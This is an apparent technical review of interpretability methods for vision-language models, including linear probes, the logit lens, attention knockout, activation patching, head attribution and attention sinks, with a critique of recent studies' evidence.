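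Averaging over patches may make the encoder look worse than it is. At 30 metres the pedestrian's box measures 49 × 92 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 image, or about 0.2% of the area, so the patches that show the pedestrian barely affect the average. Probes on the language model also used the last token, without averaging, which could account for part of the apparent recovery. But accuracy was still lower for distant objects at the end of the model, so averaging in the encoder doesn't explain all of the loss.

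The distance results also come only from simulated images. The researchers tested the 5-metre probes on real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset. Accuracy was 81.5–97.6% for pedestrian presence (168 photographs) and 61.5–90.4% for counts (52 photographs). They did not run an equivalent test for distant objects, blinkers or orientation.

### Blue bananas in ten models

Nothing in a street scene makes a left blinker more likely than a right one, but errors may have a different cause when the image contradicts what is usually true. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 493 images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. It gives their sizes as 7 to 72 billion parameters, but lists BLIP-2 with a language model of only 2.7 billion.

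At the last layer, the visible colour outscored the usual one in 58% of images for InternVL2-8B and in 96% for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B. To test whether the models had encoded the colour less strongly in the images where "yellow" won, the researchers ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, then measured the distance between the two sets of activations partway through the network. The ratio of the average distance for successes to the average for failures ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models, where 1 means no difference.

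They also trained linear probes on the seven smaller models. A tenth of the way through the models, the probes had AUCs between 0.865 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their confidence was about the same on failures as on successes. For InternVL2, the probe's average confidence in the visible colour was 0.961 when the model went on to fail and 0.958 when it succeeded.

This is good evidence that the models registered the change. It is weaker evidence that they encoded "blue" as such, because the distance between two runs reflects every difference between the images, including any traces of editing. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest probes trained on specific colour labels. LLaVA-v1.5-7B was an exception, with a distance 20% larger for successes, a statistically significant difference. Some models failed too rarely for a firm comparison (LLaVA-OneVision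 had 22 failures).

Two other results are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they appear. Across the seven smaller models, the final gap between the scores for the visible and usual colours correlated strongly with success (0.847), while encoding strength did not (0.198). But the study counts a success when that gap is positive, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. The researchers also replaced the activations at every token position with those from the ordinary image, which switched 60–84% of answers to the usual colour. After a complete replacement, later layers have no information from the blue banana image, so the first word of the answer has to match the ordinary run. Replacing only some positions was more informative. Replacing image tokens switched 51–84% of answers and replacing text tokens switched 0–2%, so at the layers tested the colour was still mostly in the image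 tokens.

A second set of 727 images reversed the usual sizes of objects. The researchers treat those results cautiously because answers to the "bigger" and "smaller" versions of the question agreed only 48–54% of the time. How a model answers when the image conflicts with expectation is also a separate question from whether it encoded the image.

### Reading the encoder without training a probe

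A trained probe may learn the task itself, so its accuracy can overstate what the model encoded. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly avoided this problem by comparing the encoder's vectors directly. In their matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second image has four candidate points. The readout picks the candidate whose patch vector is most similar to that of the marked point, which requires no training. Only the depth task needed a trained decoder.

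They attached four encoders to the same language model without changing the encoders' weights. The results below are for SigLIP, the type of encoder MedGemma uses.

| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two objects | 39.1% | 30.4% | 31.5% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 63.2% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
| Say which object is closer | 84.0% | 66.3% | 61.2% |
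| Match parts with the same function | 24.8% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Match artistic style | 74.4% | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| Find the odd object out | 58.7% | 32.0% | 30.7% |

On five of the six tasks, the full model scored at most 1.3 points higher with the real image than with a blank one. Readouts of the image tokens generally stayed accurate until near the end of the language model, so the information had not simply been lost along the way. On most tasks, retraining the language model also helped more than retraining the encoder or projector.

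The readout's task is easier, though, because it receives the coordinates of the marked points, while the full model has to find the dots and their letters in the image. This difference could explain some of the gap on the matching tasks. Retraining tests more directly whether the information is usable. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), retraining only the query and key matrices of selected attention heads raised scores on matching parts of objects by 25 to 28 points, most of what the models had been missing. Retraining other, comparable heads helped less.

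Studies of other tasks find that visual information is lost at different stages. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that a surface's slant could be read from the image tokens entering the language model, but the answers didn't follow it. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model could count up to 99 characters in text but failed almost completely on Go boards with more than 49 stones, the limit of its visual training. The paper traces this to a failure to connect quantities with number words. With charts, the loss seems more likely to occur in the handover to the language model. Probes in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) located data points with 100% accuracy in the encoders but never reached that level in the language models.

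### Attention to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured attention instead of probe accuracy. For questions where people had drawn boxes around the relevant evidence in the image, they compared attention to image tokens inside and outside the boxes. Early layers attended mostly to the text, while deeper layers concentrated on the evidence, even when the model's answer was wrong.

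The researchers interpret this as models perceiving the evidence and then failing to use it. The finding is evidence against the idea that wrong answers generally come from attending to the wrong place. But as the four-patch example showed, attention weights don't show what information a head takes from a patch. A model could attend to the base of the left lung and still encode the fluid there as normal lung. To call a wrong answer about the fluid a cognitive failure, a tester would need a probe that can detect the fluid in the model's activations.

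### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled images and training. The logit lens needs neither. It takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the model's own final step to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. In the notation of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the score of word $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$s_t^{(\ell)}=\text{LN}\!\left(h^{(\ell)}\right)\cdot W[t]$$

where LN is the model's final normalisation and $W[t]$ holds the output weights for that word. The method dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT by a writer called nostalgebraist.

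Nooralahzadeh and colleagues apply it to the last token to follow an answer as it forms. In the colour test, "blue" overtook "yellow" on average 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL. An early crossover did not guarantee a correct answer. LLaVA-OneVision crossed at 60% and got 96% of the colours right, while InternVL2 crossed at 66% and got 58% right.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) took the lens to the image tokens. As Theodoridis and colleagues describe it, they examined how well each image token encodes the object in its own patch through the layers of the language model. In the invented case, a tester could take the image token at the base of the left lung and list its highest-scoring words at each layer. If "fluid" rises to the top at layer 20, that token probably encodes something the model associates with fluid. If "fluid" never appears, the result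 means much less, for several reasons:

- Training normally grades only the words of the answer, so nothing forces an image token to resemble a word. Work by Nikankin and colleagues that Theodoridis and colleagues cite found that visual representations align well with language only deep in the network.
- Some visual details have no name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found a much larger gap between internal features and answers for things that are hard to name, and a list of words can't reveal a shape that has none.
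- A word can have several tokens. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues checked six written forms of each colour instead of one, the average rank of the correct colour in BLIP-2 improved from 170 to 2.8.

### When a probe succeeds on information the model doesn't use

A probe can score well by chance, by learning the task itself, or by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. Each possibility needs its own control.

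To check whether a probe's score could be due to chance, testers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this 1,000 times per probe and used the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold. A probe trained on the real labels should score above it.

Control tasks check how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning. The tester invents a meaningless label, for instance by randomly assigning "A" or "B" to each X-ray machine in the data, and trains the same kind of probe on it. If the probe learns this label as well as it learns "effusion", its success with effusions is weak evidence about how the model represents them. The driving study has a partial control of this kind, since probes for presence started at chance in the earliest layers. A linear probe evidently couldn't detect the pedestrian until the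 encoder had processed the image further.

Testers can check whether a probe has learned a shortcut by trying it on different material, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with real photographs. They also compared the weights of probes trained on different image sets. The weights for pedestrian presence and barrel presence were generally more similar to each other than to the weights for other properties. The weights of the two orientation probes had little similarity (at most 0.20, where 1 means identical direction).

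None of these controls shows that the answer depends on the encoded information. Testing that requires changing the activations. Theodoridis and colleagues asked for a description of each scene, then added the probe's weights to the activations to push them towards the opposite state. This removed pedestrians from 94–100% of the descriptions that had mentioned them, and usually changed how the blinker was described as well (76.6–100%). It didn't work for orientation.

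These rates are generous because the researchers tried five strengths on each image and counted a success if any of them worked. Pushing along a random direction at the same five strengths would show how often the description changes anyway. In DriveFusionQA, pushing along the direction for pedestrian counts changed only 3 of 38 valid descriptions, yet the model answered direct counting questions correctly 83.4% of the time. Its answers must depend on the count somehow. They may depend on it through a different direction, or the settings may have been poor.

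A more controlled version would exchange only what the probe detects. If $h_1$ comes from the film with fluid and $h_2$ from its healthy copy, the tester replaces $h_1$ with

$$h_1'=h_1+\frac{w\cdot h_2-w\cdot h_1}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The probe now gives the same score as it does for the healthy film, and everything orthogonal to $w$ is unchanged. If the model's answer changes from "Yes" to "No", and a random change of equal size doesn't have this effect, the answer depends on the direction $w$. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using the information about the fluid, or it may be using a copy stored elsewhere.

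### When a linear probe fails on information that is there

A linear probe can find a property only if a single weighted sum of the activations separates it. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), a linear probe could no longer read depth by the final layer of the model under study, but a small neural network trained on the same activations could, with an error of 0.074. The best layer of a separate vision encoder gave an error of 0.073. A tester who used only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the depth information was gone. The researchers then wrote depth features in a simple linear form onto the image tokens entering the language model, and the language model could use them.

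Pooling can also hide information, as it did with the blinker. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* warns that low scores from its averaged probes indicate limited recovery, "not necessarily absent information". If a probe fails, a tester should keep the patches separate, add training images and try a small non-linear probe. The control tasks matter even more for the non-linear probe, because it can learn more by itself.

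A failed linear probe is stronger evidence at the last token of the last layer. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that only a linear step follows, so information in any other form can't help the answer. This is nearly exact for a choice between two single-word answers. If the model could answer reliably, the difference between its output weights for the two words would already be a successful probe. A trained probe may still fall short because it had too little training data. DriveFusionQA counted pedestrians slightly better (83.4%) than the probe on its last token did (82.2%).

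## Tracing the route from image to answer

A probe can detect information about the fluid in the image tokens and at the last position of the prompt, but it does not show how the information got from one to the other. Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers look for the route by altering attention or the vectors it produces and measuring how the answer changes.

### Cutting a connection

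In attention knockout, the researcher blocks chosen positions from attending to certain others in chosen layers. For the invented radiograph, that might mean blocking the last position from attending to the left lung base in layers 12 to 15. The software sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero, and the rest of the model runs as usual. If "Yes" then outscores "No" by less than before, the answer probably depended on that connection in those layers.

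The cut also increases the remaining weights, because they must still add up to 1. In the earlier four-patch example, blocking the lower right patch leaves weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58 on the others. The fluid entry of the output falls from 3.35 to 0.58, as intended, but the bone entry rises from 0.16 to 0.85. The answer could then change because of the extra bone signal rather than the missing fluid.

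Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, use a gentler version called mean ablation. They leave the connection open but replace the keys and values of the image tokens with averages from 100 photographs, so the head still receives image input, but not from any one image.

### Swapping an activation

Activation patching needs two inputs and takes a few more steps:

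1. Choose a clean input and a changed one that should lead to different answers, such as the film with the effusion and a copy with the fluid painted out.
2. Choose a measure of the answer, such as the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No".
3. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations from the clean run.
4. Choose a position, a layer and, if needed, a single attention head.
5. Run the changed input again, overwrite that one activation with the saved one, and let the later layers compute their outputs from it.
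6. Calculate how much of the difference between the two answers has come back, then repeat for other places and other pairs of films.

With $m$ for the answer measure, the normalised recovery is

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{changed}}}$$

Suppose the margin is +3 for the clean film, −1 for the changed film and +2 after patching. Then $R$ = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch left the margin unchanged, 1 means that it restored the clean margin, and a negative value means that it moved the margin further from the clean value. A different component might also recover 0.75 by itself, so a recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that the component is responsible for three quarters of the effect.

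The patch can also go the other way, from the changed run into the clean one. This tests whether a head is necessary for the answer, while patching into the changed run tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads both carry the fluid signal and either is enough, copying one of them into the changed run restores "Yes", but corrupting one in the clean run has no effect. If the model needs both heads, copying one restores nothing, and corrupting one is enough to lose the answer.

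The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of patch. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked two video models to choose between two descriptions of a clip. On questions about the order of events, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 77% of the time when they compared the scores of the letters A and B, but only 43% of the time, worse than guessing, when they compared the probabilities of the two full sentences. With sentences containing "while", the model preferred the correct one in only 13% of cases. Tracing sentence probabilities therefore partly traces the model's preference for certain wordings.

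### Choosing the changed image

A patch restores whatever differs between the two images, so the images should differ only in the property under study. If the changed image is another patient's X-ray, an attention head that encodes heart size or pacemaker position could produce a high recovery.

Blurring the film or adding noise to remove the fluid also changes almost everything else in the image, and the result may be unlike anything in the model's training. Suppose the model has learned to answer "No" when a film is too poor to read. The blurred film might then have a margin of −1, and restoring a head that encodes only image sharpness could raise it to +2. That head's recovery would be 0.75, as before, even though it carries no information about the fluid. A head that does carry this information could also be missed, because restoring it may have no effect if later layers treat the whole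 image as unreadable.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) removed objects from photographs by painting in plausible background. Because a model can infer a missing object from its surroundings, they kept a pair of original and edited photographs only if the model recognised the object in the original and no longer reported it after the edit. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 passed this test for all three models. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used synthetic pictures of black dots, changing the number of dots but otherwise keeping the layout the same.

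Filtering like this excludes the grounding failures, in which the object had no effect on the model's answer. Kim and colleagues similarly studied only photographs that the model had named correctly. The recovery formula is also undefined for a failure in which the model answers "Yes" by the same margin with and without fluid, because the denominator is zero. To study a missed effusion, a researcher could enlarge the painted fluid until the model reports it, use that film as the clean input, and find where copying its activations into the run on the original film corrects the answer. That would identify a point where the stronger signal is enough to correct the answer, which may not be where the weaker signal failed.

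### Counting dots and naming objects

Che and colleagues patched activations from the changed image into the model's run on the clean one, using 100 pairs of dot images and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. They counted how often the answer switched to the number in the changed image. Patching all the image tokens had a strong effect up to about layer 15 and a much weaker one afterwards. Patching the last position of the prompt showed the reverse pattern, and its effect peaked at layer 23. They conclude that the number passes from the image tokens to the last position between layers 15 and 22. Logit lens results fit this account, since the correct number first entered the ten highest-scoring words at the last position between layers 19 and 26.

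The two ends of these curves had to look roughly as they do, because replacing every image token early on is almost the same as swapping the picture, and by the final layer only the last position can affect the answer. The informative results are the layers where the effect moves from the image tokens to the last position, and the negligible effect of patching the question tokens. The second result is inconclusive, though, because the untouched image tokens still held the original number, and later layers could have read it from there.

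Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a different task. They asked ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families to name the main object in a photograph. Within a small set of the most important heads, they blocked one text token at a time from reading the image. The last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's reply, mattered far more than the words of the question. When only those last tokens could read the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98% of its score for the correct word, and the other models kept 82–99%. The researchers suggest that the question's meaning reaches these tokens first and then guides what they read from the image.

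### When the prompt contains the possible answers

Other studies describe a less direct route. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) summarises earlier work in which visual information enters the question tokens in the early-to-middle layers and moves from there to the answer. In their video study, Testa and colleagues also found that text in the prompt carried most of the visual information, and they could identify which text.

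The researchers showed 16 frames from each clip to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B and asked each model to choose the correct description from two that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walked on a carpet or a path. They then blocked the flow of information from the video to parts of the text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 1,600 pairs of descriptions for each kind of question.

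| Text blocked from the video | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

The video raised accuracy by 13 to 19 points in these four columns, so blocking the instruction and options together removed roughly 80–90% of its benefit. Nearly all of that benefit came through the options. In the options, nouns were among the words that depended most on the video, and verbs mattered more for questions about the order of events.

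It is not very surprising that the instruction carried so little, because "Choose the correct description" contains no information about the clip. A question such as "Is there fluid at the left base?" gives the model something specific to check. The wording of the prompts might also explain why the dot-counting and object-naming studies found a direct route, since their prompts contained no candidate answers for the visual information to attach to. No study here tested that explanation, which would require asking the same model about the same image with and without a list of options.

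Testa and colleagues also plot the results by layer and report that the strongest effects emerge in the middle-to-late layers. But they applied each block in every layer at once and read the layers with a logit lens. The curves therefore show when the damage becomes visible in the model's word scores, which may be well after information from the video reaches the options.

The route gets longer when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos?* (2026) forced models to answer partway through a written response and compared runs in which the video stayed readable with runs in which it was hidden from that point on. The probability of the correct option was the same in both. Information from the video reached the answer through the question when the model had not yet written anything, and through the model's own text after that. However, the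 video was not completely hidden, because the researchers left in place the model's recurrent state, a running summary that passes along the sequence outside ordinary attention.

If a radiology model drafts its findings before its conclusion, a wrong sentence early in the draft could carry the error into the conclusion. Blocking the model's access to the film while it writes the final answer would then have little effect, even if the film had shaped the draft.

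### Drawing a box around an object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues traced how LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and InternVL-3.5-8B put a box around an object. They first replaced the object's image tokens with an average token before the language model processed them. The localisation score fell from 35.3% to 5.9% for LLaVA-7B and from 72.6% to 11.3% for InternVL. Replacing a similar number of random tokens lowered the score by at most about two points. The models could still list the object in 19–33% of cases, so naming it depended on those tokens somewhat less than locating it did.

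They also copied randomly chosen object tokens into the surrounding patches, and the predicted boxes grew to match. They call this containerisation, meaning that the model draws its box around the area containing the object's tokens, however those tokens are arranged. Shuffling the tokens within the object supports this for LLaVA, whose score stayed at 35.3% for the 7B model and fell only from 47.0% to 45.2% for the 13B. InternVL's score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement evidently matters a lot for that model, although the paper describes the drop under shuffling as slight.

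To find the layers involved, the researchers blocked attention from all later tokens to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. This did the most damage in the early-to-middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle-to-late layers of InternVL. Then, using 50 images, they patched one head at a time from the run on the original photograph into the run with the object removed. Their "mediation fraction" has the same form as the recovery formula, but uses perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the correct answer is under the model) in place of the margin. The heads with the largest values were in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL. Many heads had negative values, especially in InternVL.

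Setting the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero reduced localisation much more than zeroing heads that scored near zero. The heads most important for recognising an object were mostly different, but zeroing them also damaged localisation severely. The researchers take this as evidence that the model identifies an object before it works out its extent. The comparison with low-scoring heads isn't quite fair, because the important heads cluster in a few middle layers and the low-scoring ones may not. Removing any heads from those layers might do more harm than removing heads elsewhere.

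In LLaVA-7B, the 50 heads that mattered most for naming objects and the 50 that mattered most for drawing boxes had 20 in common. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three on average. The two tasks therefore rely on mostly different heads, but clearly share more than chance would explain. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found a comparable overlap between drawing boxes and judging spatial relations, with two of the top ten heads shared in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and three in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

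### Which layers do the work

Across these studies, the layers that matter for moving visual information depend on the model, the task and the method.

| Study | Model (layers) | Task | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Recognising and boxing objects | 11–16 |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | InternVL-3.5-8B (36) | Recognising and boxing objects | 16–22 |
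| *Grounding Isn't Knowing* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Spatial relations | 16–20 |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Counting dots | 15–22 |

In LLaVA, this processing happens between a third and halfway through the network, while in Qwen2.5-VL it happens after the halfway point. The two results for Qwen2.5-VL agree well even though they come from different tasks. However, *Grounding Isn't Knowing* found weaker and more spread-out effects for drawing boxes in that model.

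Much of this pattern may be set in the language model before it is trained on images. Kim and colleagues found similar distributions of important heads in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which share a language model. The method also affects which layers appear important. The top heads that Kim and colleagues list for three LLaVA-1.5-7B examples lie in layers 14–20, somewhat later than the 11–16 in the table. They measured only the flow of information from image to text, whereas Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched heads at every position in the prompt, including the image tokens. A list of important layers from one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

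### Late retrieval and the modality gap

The vectors for images and for text tend to occupy different regions of a model's internal space, a separation called the modality gap. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, propose that this gap affects when a model uses an image. In their account, image tokens start out rich in meaning because the vision encoder has already processed them, while word tokens start out with very little. The early layers build up the meaning of the text, and the model retrieves visual information only near the end.

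Shanbhag and colleagues ran their main causal experiment on PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. They replaced the activations in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4 of the same run, then compared the outputs using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The output changed very little when they did this to the image tokens (0.20) but drastically when they did it to the text tokens (34.23). They conclude that image representations barely change across the network.

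The experiment can't establish that. If the information needed for the answer has already reached the answer position by layer 15, overwriting the image tokens will have no effect, however much they have changed. In the dot-counting study, pasting in late image tokens from a picture with a different number of dots also had little effect. The text result was also nearly inevitable, because the text tokens include the position that produces the answer, and the patch discarded ten or more layers of computation there. Pasting early image tokens into the middle layers caused a larger change (0.89), which suggests that the model was still using the image tokens at that stage.

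Comparing the image tokens directly provides better support. Their vectors stayed similar from one layer to the next through layer 10, and the similarity between layers 14 and 15 was still about 0.91 (1 means identical direction). However, small changes can add up over several layers.

To test the role of meaning, the researchers replaced eight image tokens with the text tokens most similar to them, and attention to those positions rose. They attribute the increase to differences in how much meaning the two kinds of token carry. The model could also be attending more to vectors that look like text, regardless of their meaning.

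The paper's attempt to confirm the late route by removing attention heads gave mixed results. Switching off the 20 heads that attended most to the image lowered the share of captions judged accurate from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions rose from 68% to 72% with five or ten heads removed, then returned to 68% with 20 removed. The paper describes these results as causal evidence that the heads matter for the answers. The captioning result is weak evidence for this because there was no comparison with removing a random set of heads, and the question-answering result doesn't support it.

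### How the heads form during training

All of this work describes models that were already trained. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, instead trained small models from scratch and watched the connection between words and what they refer to develop. Their main experiment used no pictures, only transcripts of speech to children with notes describing the scene. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for when it appeared in a scene description and one for when someone said it. The model had to learn that the "book" in the scene and the spoken "book" go together.

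Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word, so lower is better. Having the right object in the scene reduced surprisal more as training went on. By the later stages, how often the two tokens had appeared near each other in the training data no longer explained much of the difference between words. Transformers and Mamba-2, a type of model without standard attention, learned the link, but an LSTM, an older recurrent design, did not.

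Researchers searched a 12-layer transformer for "aggregate heads", which carry information from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. The average number of these heads rose from 0.07 after 500 training steps to 6.7 after 20,000, mostly in layers 7 and 8. Setting their outputs to zero raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which cuts the probability of the correct word by more than half. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer left surprisal at 4.76. This comparison is firmer evidence than one with unimportant heads from anywhere in the network, because the random heads came from the same layers. "Gather heads", which collect information onto the scene token in earlier layers, did not matter, since zeroing them gave a surprisal of 4.69.

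The team repeated the experiment with real photographs and dialogues about them. After 300,000 training steps, zeroing about 34 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while zeroing random heads raised it to 8.11. At 20,000 steps, about 32 heads already met the definition, but removing them had almost the same effect as removing random ones (surprisal of 9.96 and 9.95), which suggests that heads can show the right pattern long before the answer depends on them.

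Wu and colleagues also found heads with this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B but didn't intervene on them, so their work doesn't show whether the mechanism works the same way in a full-size model.

### When other components make up for a missing one

Kim and colleagues first blocked one head at a time from reading the image. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the correct word's score. Some heads must still matter, because the model named the objects correctly.

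Suppose two heads carry the fluid signal, and the score is 1 when both work, 0.9 when only one works and 0 when neither does. Blocking either head alone lowers the score by only 0.1, which looks minor, but blocking both lowers it to 0.

Head attribution, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, gets around this by blocking many heads at once. For each image, they block a random 75% of all heads and record the score of the correct word, and they do this 10,000 times. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the score from which heads were working:

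$$\hat{\pi}(x)=\sum_n \theta_n x_n+b$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is working and 0 if it is blocked, and $\theta_n$ is that head's estimated contribution. In the two-head example, the second head is working 25% of the time. With the first head working, the average score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925. With it blocked, the average is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The regression therefore estimates the first head's contribution as the difference, 0.70. This is seven times the single-knockout estimate because the second head, which acts as the first head's backup, is usually blocked.

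The regression explained 77–92% of the variation in scores across the ten models. The estimated contributions were stable when the researchers reworded the prompt or used sketches and clip art. They had no clear relation to how much each head attended to the image. The method is slow, taking about 0.8 hours per image on a single graphics processor with the 7B model. It also describes a model with most of its heads missing, which may not behave like the intact one.

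Kim and colleagues then tested the ranking with two measures. Faithfulness is how much of the score remains when only the chosen heads are working, and completeness is how much remains when only the chosen heads are blocked. An ideal set scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. In the two-head example, either head alone has a near-ideal faithfulness of 0.9, but blocking it also leaves 0.9 of the score. In the real models, the researchers had to block far more heads to bring the score below 0.2 than they had to leave working to keep it above 0.8. This gap grew with model size.

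This seems to contradict Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who describe "low-redundancy pathways" in which a few heads carry nearly all of the effect. Part of the difference arises because copying one head into a run without the object shows what that head can restore, but not whether other heads could have done the same. They also removed heads cumulatively, which is better evidence, but that test concerns drawing boxes, which may have fewer backup heads than naming things.

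Schaumlöffel and colleagues' own data also show another kind of redundancy. InternVL receives each photograph twice, once as a small overview and once as detailed tiles. Removing the object from only the overview lowered the score for naming it by 9.5 points, and removing it from only the tiles lowered the score by 6.6. Removing it from both lowered the score by 50.1. For naming objects, each view therefore compensates for most of the loss of the other, although the researchers call the relationship synergy rather than redundancy. Whole layers can be dispensable too. According to *What's in the Image?* (2024), a quarter of the layers were sufficient in InternVL2 and half in LLaVA-1.5 under attention knockout.

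A backup head may have been carrying the signal all along, or later heads may change what they do once the first head is removed. Earlier research on language models calls the second process self-repair. Kim and colleagues suggest self-repair as a reason why single knockouts have so little effect, but their results fit both possibilities. Recording the later heads' outputs before and after the removal would help distinguish the two.

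Redundancy limits what researchers can conclude about a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Che and colleagues identified 43 of Qwen2.5-VL's 784 heads as important for counting by patching one head at a time, and they say that backup heads make a complete circuit impractical to isolate. A head missing from that list may still carry the count. In the invented case, if a researcher removed a head that passes on the words "known left effusion", the model might still answer "Yes" because of those words, using another route. The request could therefore still have caused the error. To rule out a route through the text, the researcher would have to block every head's access to those words at the same time and compare the result with blocking an equally long, irrelevant part of the request.

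## Identifying the attention heads that select an image region

Kim and colleagues' head attribution method runs the model 10,000 times per image to estimate what each head contributes. Measuring attention takes less compute. If researchers already know where the evidence is, such as the base of the left lung, they can run the model normally, record how much attention each head sends there, and keep the heads that send the most. These heads are only candidates, so researchers then steer or mask them to test whether they matter. Recent studies disagree about which ones do.

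### Scoring a head

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, show that most of these methods fit one formula. In its commonest form, a head's score on one image is

$$m=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in Q}\Big(\sum_{j\in T}A_{ij}\Big)$$

and its overall score is the average of $m$ over all the images. Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which token $i$ attends to token $j$ in that head, $T$ is the set of image tokens that cover the target region, and $Q$ is the set of tokens whose attention the researcher reads. Suppose that in the invented radiograph $Q$ contains two question tokens, and a head sends 0.30 of the attention from one and 0.50 from the other to the lung base. Its score for that film is 0.40. If it scores 0.20 on a second film, its average is 0.30.

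The formula leaves three choices open:

- Whose attention to read. Researchers have used the tokens of the question, the last token of the prompt, and the tokens of the answer as the model writes it.
- How to add up the attention. The formula sums it over the region. An alternative gives the head 1 if its single most-attended token lies in the region and 0 otherwise. If ten lung-base tokens receive 0.04 each and a token in the corner of the film receives 0.10, the sum is 0.40 but the alternative score is 0.
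- How to combine images. A head that scores 0.9 on one film in ten and 0 on the rest averages 0.09, which beats a head that scores 0.08 on every film. Counting how often each head ranks near the top would probably reverse that order.

### Attention sinks

A token can attract a lot of attention without being relevant. Language models direct much of their attention to a few tokens with little content, called attention sinks, such as the marker that opens the text or a full stop. A head with no relevant token to attend to must still distribute its attention, and attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to its output. *See What You Are Told* (2025) extended the idea to image tokens.

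Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for the cause in ten models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where sinks were strongest, an average of 3.9 tokens per image received 66% of the attention to the image. This threshold suits images with thousands of tokens. The invented radiograph has only 256, so a sink would need at least 39% of the attention to the image, and there could be no more than two.

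The keys of these tokens point in almost the same direction as the text sink's key. Copying the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens gave those eight 91–97% of the attention to the image, while a random key of the same length gave them at most 9%.

The team then edited the sinks' keys to remove this alignment. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's share of attention rose, and 99% of the answers stayed the same. But the most-attended image token, which was never on the object in question before the edit, was on it in 47% of images afterwards. A raw heat map can therefore highlight an irrelevant corner of a film even when the model has read the right area.

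The language model seems to determine whether sinks form. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks took 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) similarly found that the vision encoder's sink tokens receive little attention in the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) identifies sinks in both the vision encoder and the language model by unusually large values in certain entries of their vectors. However, Zhang and colleagues found that detectors based on the size of a token's vectors failed in some model families, while detectors based on the direction of its key worked in all seven models that had strong sinks.

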